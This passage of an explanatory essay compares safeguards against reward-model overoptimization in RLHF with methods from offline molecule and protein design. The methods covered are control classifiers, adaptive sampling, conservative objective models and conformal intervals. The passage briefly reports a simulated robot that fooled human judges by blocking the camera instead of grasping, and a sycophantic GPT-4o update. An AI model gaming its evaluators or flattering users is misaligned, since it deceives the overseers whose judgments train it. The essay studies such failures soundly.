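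Chen and colleagues also show that the choice of the second response in a pair affects how many comparisons the developer needs. Suppose two new answers score 5 and 6 points higher than the reference policy's answer. Judges will prefer them to the reference answer 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and the developer would need about 2,000 comparisons of each to tell those rates apart at two standard errors. Comparing the new answers with each other would take only about 15 comparisons to show which is better. Chen and colleagues' algorithm therefore replaces the policy that supplies the second response from time to time.

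A bonus isn't always necessary. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove that an algorithm can learn quickly by following its current best estimate if the available responses vary enough in every feature. The result is theoretical, and a developer would have to check that condition for the features in use.

### Why labels are harder to rely on than yields

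ICI's chemical runs gave quick results, and reading a yield took no special judgment, whereas in fields such as medicine each preference label may require an expert. Collecting fresh human feedback at intervals is the standard remedy for overoptimization, but Zhang and colleagues call it "costly and slow". Han and colleagues say that companies often assemble comparisons in advance because coordinating annotators is difficult. If the policy keeps training while a batch is being labelled, the labels may describe responses it no longer gives.

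Labellers may also be unable to tell which answer is right. If they choose the right one 73% of the time, 15 labels are enough to distinguish this from chance at two standard errors, but at 55% it takes about 400. If a wrong answer is so persuasive that they choose the right one only 45% of the time, more labels strengthen the reward model's preference for the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training converges on the preferences of whoever supplies the labels, whether or not those match the true preferences.

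When OpenAI announced its work with Christiano and colleagues in 2017, it described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging the videos into thinking it was grasping the object. Fresh labels don't help in such a case, because the judges reward the trick again in each round. A second camera angle would have helped. An engineer who doubts a measured yield can weigh the product or send a sample to another laboratory, but there may be no equivalent check for a long legal argument or a plan with distant consequences.

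Bayesian optimization usually treats a bad trial as only a wasted measurement. Factories can't assume this, which is why NIST's engineer has safety limits and why evolutionary operation makes only small changes to a running plant. A bad chatbot answer usually does little damage if only an annotator sees it, but in an A/B test the answers go to users, as they did when OpenAI tested its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A realistic trial of an agent that sends messages or spends money means letting it act. Measurement and deployment are then the same step, so a developer who adds a bonus for uncertainty also puts the people affected at more risk.

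## Do the same safeguards work when designing molecules and proteins?

The same safeguards sometimes work for molecules and proteins. In simulations, keeping the search near the data has prevented bad proposals, and corrected prediction intervals have shown where predictions stop being useful. On several biological tasks, though, a search with no safeguard did just as well. Molecules and proteins are a good test case because a laboratory can make and measure a proposed design before anyone uses it.

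Most of this work concerns offline model-based optimization, in which a researcher fits a predictor to a fixed set of past measurements, then searches for a design that scores higher than any already measured. Unlike Bayesian optimization, this method takes no new measurements during the search. For a protein, the design is a sequence of amino acids, and the measurement might be how brightly the protein glows. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) explains that new measurements can be expensive, as with proteins, or dangerous, as with aircraft. A developer who trains a reward model once and then optimizes a policy against it has the same problem, because the reward model gets no new data during optimization.

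### Did the search create the gap?

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, optimized molecules against one predictor and checked them with two others. They took three sets of molecules from ChEMBL, a public database, each labelled as active or inactive against a particular protein (EGFR, JAK2 or DRD2). They split each set in half and trained three classifiers:

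- an optimization model, on the first half
- a model control, on the same half with a different random seed
- a data control, on the second half

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and a molecule's score was the share of trees that classified it as active. Three search algorithms, each run ten times, then looked for molecules that the optimization model scored highly.

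The optimization scores rose, but both control scores ended up below them on average and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches had exploited quirks of one classifier and its data. They advised stopping when the control scores stop rising.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, tested whether the classifiers agreed before any search. They set aside a tenth of the molecules before training, added close chemical variants to enlarge the sample, and scored it with all three classifiers. Among the molecules with the highest optimization scores, the data control's scores already differed from the optimization scores by about 0.3. For EGFR, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the optimization model and below 0.2 with the data control.

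They then calculated the range of control scores to expect from ordinary molecules with the same optimization scores as the generated ones. The control scores during the searches didn't fall below that range. The data sets were also very small, with few active molecules. The EGFR set has 40 active molecules out of 842, so each classifier learned from only about 20 active ones. The DRD2 set has 59 out of 842, and the JAK2 set has 140 out of 667.

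This is the optimizer's curse again, and it arises whether the molecules come from a list or from a generator. Langevin and colleagues therefore change the explanation of the problem more than the warning about it, because a chemist who trusted the top scores would still be disappointed. In the held-out molecules, the gap between the optimization score and the data control score grew as the optimization score rose, while the gap between the optimization score and the model control score did not, so an ensemble that varied only the seed would have given little warning.

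Langevin and colleagues also repeated the searches in two cases where the classifiers agreed on held-out molecules, and the large gap disappeared. For JAK2, they used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three molecules in each final branch, which makes a forest less sensitive to single examples. For another protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the data. The ALDH1 test is less convincing because classifiers trained on such similar molecules can share errors. In both cases, the searches also started closer to the data, from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample of ChEMBL.

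Even in these two cases, where the classifiers agreed, one of the generators produced molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and chains of sulphur atoms, which no drug chemist would want. None of the three classifiers detected the problem. Langevin and colleagues concede that their results don't rule out exploitation, and a later review, *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026), still lists it as a risk for generators trained by reinforcement learning.

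### Staying near the data

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, limit the search with a generative model, which learns what the sequences in the data look like and gives each possible sequence a probability p(x). Their target is

p(x | success) = p(x) · P(success | x) / P(success)

where success means that the measured property exceeds some high threshold, and the predictor supplies P(success | x). The formula resembles the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with p(x) in place of the reference policy and a probability of success in place of exp(r/β).

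Sequences that pass the threshold are usually too rare to find by sampling from p(x). The method therefore starts with an easy threshold and raises it in stages. At each stage, it draws sequences from a search model q(x), weights each one by

[p(x)/q(x)] · P(success | x)

and refits the search model to the weighted sequences. The ratio p/q pulls every stage back towards the original data. Without it, the search would drift much as a policy does when its developer keeps resetting the reference policy.

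The protection depends on the predictor's probabilities reflecting its uncertainty. Suppose 99% of the sequences from p(x) are ordinary and 1% are odd. If the predictor gives an odd sequence a 90% chance of success and an ordinary one a 10% chance, odd sequences make up 8% of the result. If it instead gives an ordinary one only a 0.01% chance, odd sequences make up 99%.

Brookes and colleagues tested the method on simulated protein fluorescence. They trained the predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of a real dataset, so the search for bright proteins relied on predictors fitted only to dim ones. A separate model, fitted to the whole dataset, supplied the "true" brightness. Their method found brighter proteins than the other seven methods they compared. Three methods that ignored p(x) found proteins with high predicted brightness but low true brightness. Two of these accounted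 for the predictor's uncertainty, and the predictors included ensembles of 5 and 20 networks, so uncertainty estimates alone weren't enough here.

### Lowering predictions where the search goes

Trabucco and colleagues apply pessimism while training the predictor. During training, their method starts from measured designs, takes 50 steps in the direction that most increases the prediction, and notes where it ends up. It then adjusts the predictor f̂ to minimize

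½ · average of (f̂(x) − y)² over the data + α · [average f̂ where the search ends − average f̂ over the data]

The first part fits the measurements. The second lowers predictions for the designs the search reaches and raises them on the data, so that predictions don't fall everywhere. The final search starts from the best measured design and takes the same number of steps, which keeps it in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

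They prove that if α is large enough and the true function is reasonably smooth, the predictions at these end points won't exceed the true values on average. But predictions can meet this condition and still rank the points wrongly. In the earlier example, the true response is x − x²/4 and the line fitted at −1 and 1 has a slope of 1. Suppose the search moves three units uphill from each point, to 2 and 4. With α = 0.25, the slope falls to 0.25, and the line predicts 0.25 at x = 2 and 0.75 at x = 4. The true values there are 1 and 0. The predictions and the true values now have the same average, 0.5, but the line still ranks the worse point higher. Unlike a line, a neural network can bend, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that it will bend in the right place.

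Across seven benchmark tasks, the conservative model had an average normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, an ordinary search using the mean of an ensemble. None of that advantage came from biology:

| Task | Best in the data | Ordinary search | Ensemble mean | Adaptive sampling | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.864 |
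| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.927 | 0.945 |
| Ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.699 |

The fluorescence task barely distinguishes the methods, since eight of the ten that Trabucco and colleagues compared scored 0.864 or 0.865. The DNA sequences are eight letters long, so there are only 65,536 possibilities and a search has little room to go wrong.

The safeguards mattered more when the task was to design a simulated four-legged robot's body, where the ordinary search scored 0.293, well below the 0.565 of the best design in the data. But adaptive sampling, which stays near the data, scored only 0.141 when the task was to set the 5,126 weights of a robot's controller, while the best controller in the data scored 1.0. Its generative model had only 3,200 examples from which to learn what a working set of weights looks like. The conservative model, which needs no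 generative model, was the only method to beat the best measured design on every task.

### Intervals that allow for the search

Ordinary conformal margins stop being reliable once an optimizer chooses the new cases. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, correct for this when the researcher knows how the search picks its designs. In their main experiment, the chance of proposing a sequence is proportional to

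exp(λ · predicted brightness)

This is the optimal policy under a KL penalty when all sequences start out equally likely and λ = 1/β. With λ = 6, one extra point of predicted brightness makes a sequence about 400 times as likely.

To build an interval for a designed protein, the method tries each possible brightness y. It adds the protein to the data with that brightness, then compares the protein's prediction error with those of the measured proteins. Each error comes from a predictor fitted without that protein. Measured proteins that the search would have been likely to propose get more weight in the comparison, and y stays in the interval if the designed protein's error isn't unusually large by this weighted standard. Earlier methods also used weights, but they assumed that the data didn't affect which proteins the search was likely to propose. Here the data do affect this, so the method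 recalculates the weights with each protein left out in turn.

The test used two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. A laboratory had already measured all 8,192 combinations of these differences, so Fannjiang and colleagues could look up the result for any design, to which they added realistic measurement noise. They trained on 96, 192 or 384 of the combinations and ran 2,000 trials for each setting. For blue fluorescence, the 90% intervals contained the measured value about 90% of the time and never more than 92.4%, so they were hardly wider than necessary.

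The intervals could still be very wide. With 96 training proteins and λ = 4, many covered the whole range of brightness in the dataset, so a biologist could learn nothing from them. But the intervals also helped show when to stop increasing λ. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2 designs became less likely to have an interval entirely above the brightness of one of the parent proteins. For blue fluorescence, increasing λ to 6 was still worthwhile. The predictions alone would have suggested continuing in both cases.

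In a second test, Fannjiang and colleagues trained a neural network on about 7.5 million measured sequences for the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and used 10,000 more to set the intervals. Coverage stayed close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7, but by λ = 7 more than 17% of designs had an infinite interval. An infinite interval always contains the true value, so the finite ones had to contain it only about 88% of the time for overall coverage to reach 90%.

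In the basic version of the method, a 90% interval becomes infinite when the new design carries more than a tenth of the total weight. With 10,000 calibration sequences, that happens when the search is roughly 1,100 times as likely to propose the design as the original sampling was. An infinite interval means the method has too little relevant evidence to set a margin.

### In the laboratory

Unlike these three tests, *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering* (2025) involved making new proteins. It used METL, a model that combines biophysical simulation with measured data. After training on 64 examples of green fluorescent protein, METL was used to design variants with five or ten mutations, including some mutations absent from those examples. None of the variants was brighter than the natural protein, but many gave a stronger total signal, which suggests that cells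 produced more of the protein or that it was more stable.

That is a respectable result for so few examples, since proteins with ten mutations could easily have stopped working. The choice of measurement matters here, because a laboratory that recorded only the total signal would have counted many of these designs as improvements. The result alone isn't evidence of overoptimization, because that would require measured brightness to fall as predicted brightness rose.

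*Active learning-guided optimization of cell-free biosensors for lead testing in drinking water* (2025) took a more cautious approach. It trained a model on pairs of protein variants, labelled by whether the sensor's properties went up or down from one to the other. The model edits sequences that the laboratory has already tested, rather than predicting a score, to try to push their properties somewhat beyond those in the data. The paper reports that this overcame limitations of scoring models and of directed evolution, in which biologists repeatedly mutate a protein and keep the best variants.

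The review *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation* (2026) likewise says that rounds of prediction and measurement reduce the number of experiments needed. This supports Box and Wilson's general approach. It is less informative about individual safeguards, because the sensor project used tested starting points, limited edits and new measurements together.

### What carries over to reward models

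A developer can easily copy the baseline that Langevin and colleagues used by training a second reward model on separate comparisons and having both models score ordinary responses from the reference policy. Some gap between the two models' scores will appear among the top-scoring responses. If optimized responses with the same proxy reward show a larger gap, the policy has probably found something that ordinary responses don't contain. The check has no baseline for scores higher than any ordinary response receives, and it misses errors that both reward models share.

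*Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023) also trained something very like a reward model, a score fitted to chemists' preferences, and used it to steer a molecule generator. The generator produced reasonable-looking molecules when steered toward better scores, and long floppy chains and reactive groups when steered toward worse ones. The evidence comes from looking at examples, so it shows that the score captured some of the chemists' taste but not that the molecules would work.

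Conformal intervals are harder to transfer to language models. Language models supply the exact probabilities that the weights require, if the labelled responses came from a known policy. But as with coverage coefficients, small changes in probability multiply over the length of a response. To reach the ratio of 1,100, each of the 21 DNA letters that varied in the virus designs would have to become about 40% more likely, while each token of a 500-token response would have to become only 1.4% more likely. Preference labels are another obstacle, because for a single comparison the method can only return one response, the other, or both.

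The intervals also assume that the same design always has the same distribution of measured values. This holds for a protein in a fixed assay, but human judges may change their standards, and even a valid interval would cover their verdict, not the answer's quality. Laboratory measurements can also fail to capture the full goal. The virus experiment measured whether the shell packages its genetic cargo, which is only the first thing the shell must do in a gene therapy.

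Designers can also tolerate more failures, because a laboratory can test a batch of designs and keep only the best. Trabucco and colleagues therefore let each method propose 128 designs and scored it on the best one. They separately report the median score, which is a better guide to what a chatbot's users would get, because those users read whatever the policy writes.
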